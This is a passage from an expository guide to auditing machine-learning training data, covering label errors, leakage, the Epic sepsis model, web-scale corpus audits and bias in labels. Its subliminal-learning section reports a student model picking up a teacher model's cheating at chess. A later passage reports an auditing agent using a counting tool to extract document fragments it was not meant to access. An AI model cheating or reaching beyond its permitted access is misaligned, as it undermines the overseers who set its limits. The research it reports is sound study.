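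The model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote, and among comparable postings, the missed jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It tended to miss remote offers that were mentioned once in a long posting, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The errors therefore put well-paid remote jobs in the on-site group, which narrowed the pay gap by lowering the remote average and raising the on-site average.

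To separate the effects of the model's false flags and its misses, Farahat treated the employers' own markings as correct, which gave a pay gap of about 16%. Removing only the false flags left the estimate at about 8%. Removing only the misses brought it within half a percentage point of the gap based on the employers' markings. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, the estimate was about 14%, so roughly two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

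The 55% figure makes the model look worse at reading postings than it was. In an audit of 650 postings, Farahat found that only about 27% of the missed postings stated that the job was remote, and 51% didn't mention where the work took place. The employers' markings were also unreliable. When the model flagged a job that the employer hadn't marked, the text showed that the model was right 86% of the time. An auditor who assumed the employers' markings were correct would have counted the employers' omissions as model errors.

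An audit of AI labels has to include records that the AI did not flag. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 of 10,000 benefit claims as containing evidence of a disability. The auditor reads 200 of the flagged claims and finds that 10 are wrong. The auditor also reads 300 of the unflagged claims and finds that 15 do contain such evidence. Those 300 are one in 30 of the unflagged claims, so the AI missed about 450 claims and correctly flagged about 950. Its precision is about 95%, but it found only about 68% of the claims it should have. The number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 730, so the auditor should read more of the unflagged claims.

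Farahat's result comes from one dataset and one fairly small model, and misses won't always matter most. When errors are random and the category is rare, false flags usually do more damage. A pilot that covers both flagged and unflagged records can show whether misses or false flags are the bigger problem. Farahat used an AI assistant for the first reading and checked its decisions, which saves time. Auditors who do the same should use a different model from the one that wrote the labels, and a person should check a random sample of its readings, because even different models can make the same mistake.

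### Inputs from after the decision

Leaking features, which contain information from after the decision, make a model do well in tests and badly in use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

They also describe seven other types of leakage, most of which concern the test data. For example, builders may have no separate test set or may put records of the same patient in both the training and test sets. The auditor should check for these too, because they inflate accuracy in the same way.

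Kapoor and Narayanan's survey collected 20 papers that had identified errors in 17 scientific fields. All 20 reported leakage, which affected 329 studies in total. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), revised the total to 294. By May 2024, their list on Princeton University's website had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These totals are rough. For example, the first version counted all 62 studies in a review of radiology research, while the later list counts 16. The totals also don't show how common leakage is overall, because the survey covers only fields where someone had looked for errors and found them.

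Kapoor and Narayanan then reran published studies that predicted civil wars. Every study that had reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older statistical method, contained leakage. When they corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared. They could not have found any of these errors by reading the papers, so an auditor who receives only a model's reported accuracy can't rule out leakage.

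Leakage has remained common in medicine. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models that predict an outcome during a hospital stay used diagnosis codes, which staff finalise only after the patient leaves. In their test on data from 180,640 patients, a model trained on such codes predicted deaths in hospital very accurately. The codes for brain death and palliative care were among its most important inputs.

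To find leaks, the auditor can compare the dates in the decision log with the time at which staff entered each feature. The time of entry matters more than the date of the event, because staff may record an event days after it happens. Fields that staff overwrite are a particular risk. For example, if a bank updates a borrower's employment status when the borrower stops paying, the model will learn from information recorded after the default it is meant to predict. The auditor can rebuild a few rows from a backup made before the decision and check whether the values match the training data.

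The auditor can also train a model on one feature at a time. If a single feature predicts the outcome almost perfectly, it probably leaks the answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes how even patient numbers can do this when builders collect the positive and negative cases from separate sources and number them in order. In some autism screening models, according to *Label leakage unmasked*, the inputs include the answers to the questionnaire that determines the label, so the model can predict the label just by relearning the scoring rule.

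A single audit of the training data may not find every problem. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths from data on patients' first 48 hours in intensive care. The researchers left out diagnosis codes because the codes had no timestamps. In a second audit, they found that an earlier version of the model had received the total length of each patient's stay, which isn't known until the stay ends. They removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

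### The Epic sepsis model

An input can also be available in time but useless, because it shows only that staff already know the answer. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes.

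Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by researchers at the University of Michigan, reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most. They were 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

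In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between the tool's claimed and actual accuracy to the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

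In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much a sepsis prediction model depended on what clinicians already knew. They scored it on 77,582 hospital stays, changing only which predictions counted. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers excluded predictions made after such an order, the model did slightly worse than guessing.

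Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The table shows how the results depend on the version and on the predictions counted:

| Evaluation | Version | Predictions counted | AUROC |
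|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Before any sign of treatment | 0.80–0.90 |

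The 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance, because doctors order some of these tests for other reasons and excluding later predictions leaves the model with less data on each patient. But the drop from 0.87 is so large that a hospital should not have relied on the higher figure.

The second version is clearly better, and most of its accuracy remains when only early predictions count. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better labels or inputs, because Epic also changed the type of model. Most alerts are still false. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out untreated patients, for whom a warning would be most valuable.

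### Repairing the data, collecting more or stopping

Repair makes sense when the correct information exists somewhere. Builders can delete a leaking feature and retrain the model in a day, and they can fix labels easily if the errors follow a pattern. Farahat found that employers had marked as remote 98.6% of the postings that listed only "United States" as their location. Adding a rule for these postings raised the share of remote jobs correctly labelled as remote from 45% to 72%. If the errors follow no pattern, someone may have to relabel the whole training set. After any repair, the auditor should test the model again on fresh records, because its earlier accuracy may have depended on the fault.

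An auditor can check whether collecting more records of a small group would help by training the model on a quarter, half and all of the group's existing records and testing each version on the same people. If errors are still falling between half and all of the records, more records will probably help. If errors level off earlier, the problem is more likely to be in the labels or features.

If the labels are wrong, adding more records can make a biased estimate look more certain. With ten times as many postings, Farahat's estimate would have been just as biased, but its margin of error would have shrunk by about two-thirds. In 200 simulated samples as large as the original, the usual 95% confidence interval never contained the true value.

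The case for stopping use of the model is strongest when nobody can establish the right answers, or when the model does no better than chance or a simple rule once the leaks are gone. The organisation may be able to stop using it for just some people. A benefit agency with few records of people who speak little English could have staff assess their claims and keep the model for everyone else, provided those claimants don't wait longer as a result.

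Stopping can be hard once people depend on a system. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study relied on sepsis alerts for patient care, so the researchers could not turn them off to test both versions silently. But continuing by default also has drawbacks. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model, four years after the Michigan validation and three years after Epic had released a replacement.

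## Auditing web-scale training data for language and image models

An auditor of a sepsis model can ask the hospital who entered a value, but nobody can do that for CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Viewing every image at one per second would take about 400 years without a break. The people who built the dataset haven't seen them all, so they wrote programs to select which ones to keep.

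Web-scale data usually has no list of the people it should cover, and there is no original form to check each record against. The auditor may not have the same data that the model was trained on. CommonPool's makers released links to images, not the images themselves. When Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) downloaded a subset of 12.8 million for *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, only 9.8 million of the links still worked. A site owner can also replace the picture at a working link.

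### Counting and searching

Searching works best for things with a recognisable form. In June 2026, Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face for passwords and access keys. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. The company sells software for finding such secrets, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, but whether a key works can be tested directly.

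Auditors also search training data for test questions, because a model trained on them will score too well, as with the leakage described earlier. A common method checks whether any run of 13 consecutive words in a question also appears in the corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied this method to 303,139 questions from 12 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks fewer than 0.3% of questions matched. But the search covered samples of at most a million documents from each corpus, so the true rates could be higher. It would also miss paraphrased questions.

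To search a whole corpus quickly, engineers build a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can then look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons. Building the index is slow. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 99 days to index 83 terabytes on a machine with 128 processor cores.

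### Tracing output to training text

With such an index, an auditor can start from something the model wrote and look for its source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, Ai2, publishes all their training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Split the model's answer into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes.
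2. From the start of each word, find the longest stretch of the answer that appears verbatim in the training data.
3. Trim the stretches so that they don't break words.
4. Discard any stretch that lies inside a longer one.

The user then sees the matching passages highlighted, with the documents they came from. In an answer about Celine Dion, for instance, the tool matched a phrase about her birthplace in Quebec.

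A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without them. The tool also needs exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool often failed to identify the source of longer pieces of code with renamed variables. Some behaviour also has no matching passage in the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found matches mostly in the reasoning and rarely in the verdict.

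### Sampling and human review

Searching finds only what the auditor thought to look for. To find unexpected problems, someone has to read part of the data, and it is hard to choose which part.

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, used an AI agent to audit the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages that its makers filtered with one procedure. The agent could run counts over all 26.5 million documents but could read at most 300 of them. Whenever it suspected a defect, it wrote a rule to select the affected documents, for example "every page on these two free hosting services". A native speaker then labelled samples of the documents each rule selected, mixed with randomly chosen documents, without knowing which were which.

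Three runs, each costing under $3, produced seven distinct rules, and the labels supported six of them. The seventh was meant to catch machine-translated pages, but only 7% of its sample was defective, compared with 8% of the random documents. The rule for the largest problem, a farm of machine-generated pages, selected 1,408,437 documents, or 5.3% of the corpus.

That count is the exact number of documents the rule selects, not all of which are defective. The speaker judged 74% of a sample of 19 to be defective, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 88%. The number of defective documents is therefore about 1.0 million, and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 million. The study also didn't measure what the agent missed. A simpler method, in which the same AI read 300 documents that the pipeline had scored as doubtful Slovak, found more valid rules per run than the agent did. But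 only the agent provided counts and explained why the filters had let each group of pages through.

Zhang and colleagues audited a Chinese corpus without reading its documents. They took a 0.25% sample and used an algorithm to merge characters that often appear together, which turns frequently repeated phrases into single tokens. A language model then sorted these tokens into categories such as pornography and gambling, using web search results for context. This was 148 times faster than processing the whole corpus, with a relative error of about 4% in the category shares.

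They applied the method to 11 open corpora. Spam and similar content made up 83% of the tokens they counted in the Chinese part of OSCAR and 25% in mC4, but only 0.5% in WuDao, a curated Chinese collection. In Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many of these corpora, the share was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026. These figures cover only tokens of three or more Chinese characters, while most ordinary Chinese words have one or two, and spam repeats the same long phrases. The share of spam pages is probably a good deal lower, so the comparison between corpora is more informative than any single figure.

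### Illegal material and LAION-5B

Random sampling is likely to miss very rare content. LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to captioned images, contained about a thousand working links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. A random sample of a million links would have had about a 16% chance of including at least one of them. In most countries, auditors also can't lawfully collect such images to inspect them.

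Investigators compare image fingerprints, or hashes, with lists kept by child-protection organisations. A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA still matches after small changes. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used both kinds of hash on LAION-5B, along with classifiers and a search for images that resembled the confirmed ones. Classifiers and similarity searches can find new material, which hash lists do not contain, and outside parties verified new cases. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images. Developers had already used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

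LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and with Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 matching links. It calls this an upper bound on the number of links to material those organisations knew about, since many of the links were probably dead.

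The dataset may have contained more abuse images than this figure. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's list. Without his investigation, exact matching against 16 million hashes would have missed about half of what LAION removed. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended that anyone building a web dataset obtain hash lists first.

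LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication. Auditors who might find illegal material should decide in advance whom they will tell and in what order. Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded or the models already trained on it, so a few weeks' warning can matter.

Hateful text is harder to measure because people disagree about what counts as hateful. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION's earlier dataset of 400 million image-text pairs and 12.8 million from a later one of 2 billion. The rate of hateful content it detected was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. One caption, a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.90 for hatefulness. Some readers would call that ordinary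 political rhetoric, so the comparison between datasets is more reliable than the rate for either one.

### What filters remove by mistake

LAION's cleaned version also leaves out about 65 million pairs that a classifier and a keyword list together marked as suspicious, and a stricter version leaves out 176 million. Presumably most of these were legal and some were harmless. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, had already warned that automated filters wrongly remove some images and let harmful ones through.

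Filtering mistakes affect some groups more than others. The best-known evidence comes from C4, a large English corpus whose makers deleted every page containing any word on a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and recovered the deleted pages. They found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English. It had also removed many pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people without being sexual or offensive. A statistical model assigned the dialect labels and sometimes makes mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

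Many builders of image datasets also use a model called CLIP to score how well each caption fits its image, and keep only the pairs that score highly. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that this filter excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

An auditor can't tell from the finished corpus which pages the filters removed, so the organisation has to keep the unfiltered data, or at least a random sample of what each filter removed. The auditor can then calculate each filter's removal rate by dialect or by group mentioned, and have people read some of the removed pages to judge how many should have been removed.

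### Licences, consent and personal data

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who document AI training data, has carried out the largest audits of who owns the material. Its first, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models, meaning to train them further after the main training. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, extended this to 3,916 datasets. For each one, the annotators followed a chain of web pages, code repositories and papers back to the original source. They recorded both the dataset's own licence and the terms of the places its content came from:

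| | Share of content whose dataset licence restricts commercial use | Share with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 21% | 99.8% |
| Speech | 26% | 78% |
| Video | 33% | 99% |

A developer who checked only the dataset's licence would therefore miss most of the restrictions. Text data was usually restricted because some of it had been written by a model from OpenAI or another company whose terms forbid using the model's output to build competitors. The shares are by volume, so a few huge datasets affect them heavily. It's also unclear whether such terms bind someone who got the data from a third party.

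In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the websites behind C4 and two other corpora. They annotated roughly the 4,000 largest sites and a random sample, and used an internet archive to track each site's rules monthly from 2016. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated crawlers should not visit. In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's text came from sites that used this file to bar at least one AI-related crawler completely. By April 2024, such sites supplied 5% to 7% of the corpora's text, and 20% to 33% of the text from the largest sites. Terms of service that restrict crawling covered 45% of C4.

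These figures describe what site owners wanted in 2024. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so the figures don't show that its makers ignored anyone's instructions. An auditor would need to check each crawl against the version of robots.txt in force that day. A site also counts as restricted even if it bars only one company. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 26% of the text barred OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 4% barred Meta's.

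Extrapolating from a subset, Lee and colleagues estimated that about 122 million of CommonPool's English samples carry a copyright notice in the caption, the image or the file's metadata. They also checked 955 images by eye and found watermarks on 106. Software could not detect watermarks reliably. When one detector flagged an image in a standard test set, it was right 97% of the time, but on CommonPool images it was right only 43% of the time and missed nearly half of the watermarks. Before using a classifier to audit a corpus, an auditor should test it on a hand-labelled sample from that corpus.

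In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the CommonPool dataset for personal data. CommonPool's makers had run a face detector so that users' software would blur faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés.

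### Closed models

Most of this auditing is impossible when developers keep a model's training data secret. The EU and California now require public summaries, but these are brief. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that an illustrator might learn from a summary which sources a developer used and when it collected them, but California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that the practices and reasoning behind a dataset also stay hidden. For example, a summary that lists "public web pages" as a source does not show which dialects a filter removed.

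Secrecy about training data matters most when the allegations are serious. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained its chatbot on such material. Outsiders could check the hashes in an open dataset, as Thiel did, but to check xAI's data they would need a court or the company to grant access.

A developer could let auditors run searches on its own computers and see only the counts. These restrictions need testing, though. Šuppa and colleagues gave their agent a counting tool, and in one extra run the agent used it to extract fragments of documents, which they had not intended to allow.

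### Testing whether a text was in the training data

People without access to the training data often try membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts each word of the text, on the theory that it will make better predictions on text it trained on.

Membership inference attacks, which test whether a particular text was in a model's training data, work badly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public, so they could check the results. In most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. One reason is that models see most of an enormous dataset only a few times and retain little of any one text. Another is that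 membership is hard to define when a news report that was left out shares most of its sentences with one that was included.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, reports that membership inference tests are markedly more effective on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) argues for a test that gives the model the start of a text and measures how much of the rest the model reproduces.

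Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued in a 2024 paper that even a test with good average accuracy is weak evidence about whether a model was trained on a particular text, because nobody knows the test's false-alarm rate. To measure that rate, an auditor needs texts that are just like the disputed ones but that the model was certainly not trained on. People often use articles published after the model's training ended, but these mention new events and names, so the test may only be telling old articles from new ones. At a false-alarm rate of just 5%, a publisher that tests 1,000 articles should expect about 50 hits even if the developer used none of them.

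An owner who plans ahead can get better evidence that a model was trained on their text. For example, a publisher can write 1,000 versions of a meaningless sentence, pick one at random and put it on its website. If a later model was not trained on that sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will assign the highest probability to the published version. Word-for-word reproduction of a long, distinctive passage is also strong evidence, though the developer may have got the passage from someone else's copy.

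### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even an auditor who read every page of the training data might miss a problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student then gave owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The researchers reported similar results with computer code and written reasoning, and with harmful tendencies as well as animal preferences.

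In those experiments, the student picked up the trait only when it came from the same base model as the teacher. Numbers from GPT-4.1, for example, did not pass the trait to a Qwen model. The usual explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly shifts all its outputs, and that a student with the same starting weights moves toward the teacher, including its preference, by learning to imitate those outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this by showing that removing a single pattern from the teacher's internal activations while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect, and that adding the pattern to a neutral model recreated it.

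Later researchers have confirmed the effect but disagree about when it occurs. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found it in Qwen, more weakly in Gemma and hardly at all in Ministral. In the most striking case, Donald Trump appeared in about 78% of a Qwen student's answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. The preference for some animals decreased.

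In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same system prompt (its standing instructions) as in training, but in 13% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 9%.

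In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. They also found a usually far weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

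Skills and a tendency to cheat can pass this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27% to 60% on letter counting. Another student, trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%. For the chess result, the student was trained using the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than text alone. In every case, the teacher and student shared a base model.

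Inspecting the data helps little against this. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those generated by a neutral model, and it did barely better than chance. Rewriting the data does not reliably remove the effect either. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that kept only the teacher's overall frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect survived in their smaller models, although earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

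The auditor should ask which model wrote any synthetic data, what instructions and training that model had, and whether it shares a base with the model under audit. If it does, and it had a trait that would matter if passed on, the developer can train a second model from the same base on data from a neutral version of the data-writing model, then compare the second model's behavior with that of the audited model. The comparison should use the system prompt used in deployment, since a model may show the trait under one prompt but not another.

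## Tracing human bias from the data into the model

A model can pick up biases from people as well as from other models. People make the past decisions that builders use as labels, choose where to look for crime, judge which comments are offensive and write the text that language models learn from. Bias from each of these sources leaves different evidence, so each source needs its own test.

### Past decisions as labels

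By 1979, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London had written a program to choose which applicants to interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, explains that the programmer studied how colleagues chose applicants and adjusted the program until its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982, the program made all the initial selections. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

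Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, says the program learned from old admission files, while the editorial suggests that the program's author worked out the rules by studying colleagues. Either way, the school judged the program by how well it agreed with the panel. The high correlation meant that the program closely copied the panel's decisions, including its prejudice.

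An auditor could have found the problem by changing the surname on some real applications and scoring them again. Counting students would have been less useful, because the share of students with non-European names means little without the share of applicants who had them, which nobody recorded. About 12% of students at St George's had such names, compared with 5% at neighbouring Westminster Medical School, so a count would have made St George's look better.

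Amazon's recruiting tool is a better-known case, though the cause is less clear. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that the company built 500 models to rate job applicants and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon made the models neutral to particular terms but could not be sure they wouldn't discriminate through other terms. It eventually dropped the project, partly because the recommendations were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

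People often cite Amazon's recruiting tool as an example of a model learning from sexist hiring decisions. Dastin's account, which relies on five anonymous sources, doesn't say what label the models learned to predict. The tool's bias against women could also have come from the scarcity of women in the data or from missing information about the applicants.

If an auditor suspects that the label is biased, the most direct test is to retrain the model on a less biased label and change nothing else, as the researchers did in the health-care study. In the sales-job example, the new label might be the number of customers each employee kept, though it may have faults too. If the number of women among the top fifty applicants rises from 12 to 20, the change of label accounts for the increase, provided the increase is larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

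### Arrests and unequal observation

Police records reflect where officers looked as well as who broke the law. Two studies cited in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) measured this by comparing police records with independent evidence. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that because police concentrated their resources in certain areas, Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people who did. Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

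An auditor can use the same method on a crime-prediction model where an independent measure exists. Many offences have no such measure because unreported crimes aren't recorded, so the auditor has to consider a range of assumptions about the missing offences. The problem can also get worse over time if police use the model's predictions to decide where to patrol next.

### Annotators and associations in language

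Content filters learn from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that annotators' toxicity ratings correlated with markers of African American English in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that many of the original labels reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

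An auditor can test for this by having speakers of the dialect do the blind relabelling described earlier. If they disagree with the original annotators much more often on posts in African American English than on other posts, and usually label the disputed posts "harmless", the original labels are biased.

Language models can also learn stereotypes from unlabelled text. They learn which words tend to appear together, so a model trained on text in which most nurses are female and most engineers are male will tend to associate those jobs with those sexes. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such associations between pronouns and occupations, and a study in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English.

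The second result suggests a test in which the auditor writes the same statement in two dialects and compares what the model recommends for each writer. Asking the model whether it holds a stereotype is much less useful. Keita and colleagues also cite work in which models that passed explicit bias tests still favoured stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

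In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much information about gender remains after someone tries to remove it. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with a CV, essays, transcripts and three letters of recommendation. A standard language tool converted each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. A simple model using these numbers could tell men from women with an AUROC of 99.6%.

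The researchers then removed names, pronouns, titles such as "Mrs" and other obvious signs of gender before making the embeddings. The AUROC fell only to 81.3%. Many small differences between men's and women's applications remained, and a training program can combine them.

An auditor can run this test on any system by training a model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. Accurate predictions show that the audited model could reconstruct the attribute, but not that it does. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a more direct test. The auditor calculates how much each feature raised or lowered each person's score, then trains a second model, the "inspector", to predict the person's group from these contributions alone. If the inspector does better than chance, the features contribute differently to the scores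 of different groups.

This can reveal problems that don't show up in selection rates. A hiring model might add points to women's scores for one feature and subtract the same number for another, which would leave the average unchanged but harm some women and help others. However, the inspector would also succeed if one group simply had more relevant experience and the model rewarded it. The auditor has to look at which features revealed the group and decide whether they belong in the decision.

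### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Builders often include every feature they have, assuming that training will filter out the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that when the label is a biased proxy for the true outcome, adding a feature can make the model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the true outcome.

Consider two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, each with 200 offenders. In one, police arrest half of the offenders each year, and in the other they arrest a tenth. Suppose the same people offend every year and nobody is arrested by mistake. Among people with no arrest last year, the next year looks like this:

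| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest last year | 900 | 980 |
| Offend next year | 100 (11%) | 180 (18%) |
| Police arrest them next year | 50 (5.6%) | 18 (1.8%) |

A clean record is stronger evidence that someone doesn't offend in the heavily policed area, because police there would probably have caught an offender. People with clean records there are less likely to offend than people with clean records elsewhere, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained to predict arrests will use the neighbourhood to rate them as riskier, which is accurate for arrests but not for crime. Without data on the neighbourhood, the model would give everyone with a clean record the same score, which is closer to their true risk of offending.

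To state the general result, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the feature someone wants to add. The simple model predicts *s* = E[*Y*′ | *X*] and the complex one predicts *c* = E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*]. The difference between their squared errors on the true outcome is:

E[(*c* − *Y*)²] − E[(*s* − *Y*)²] = *G* − 2 E[Cov(*c*, *Y* | *X*)]

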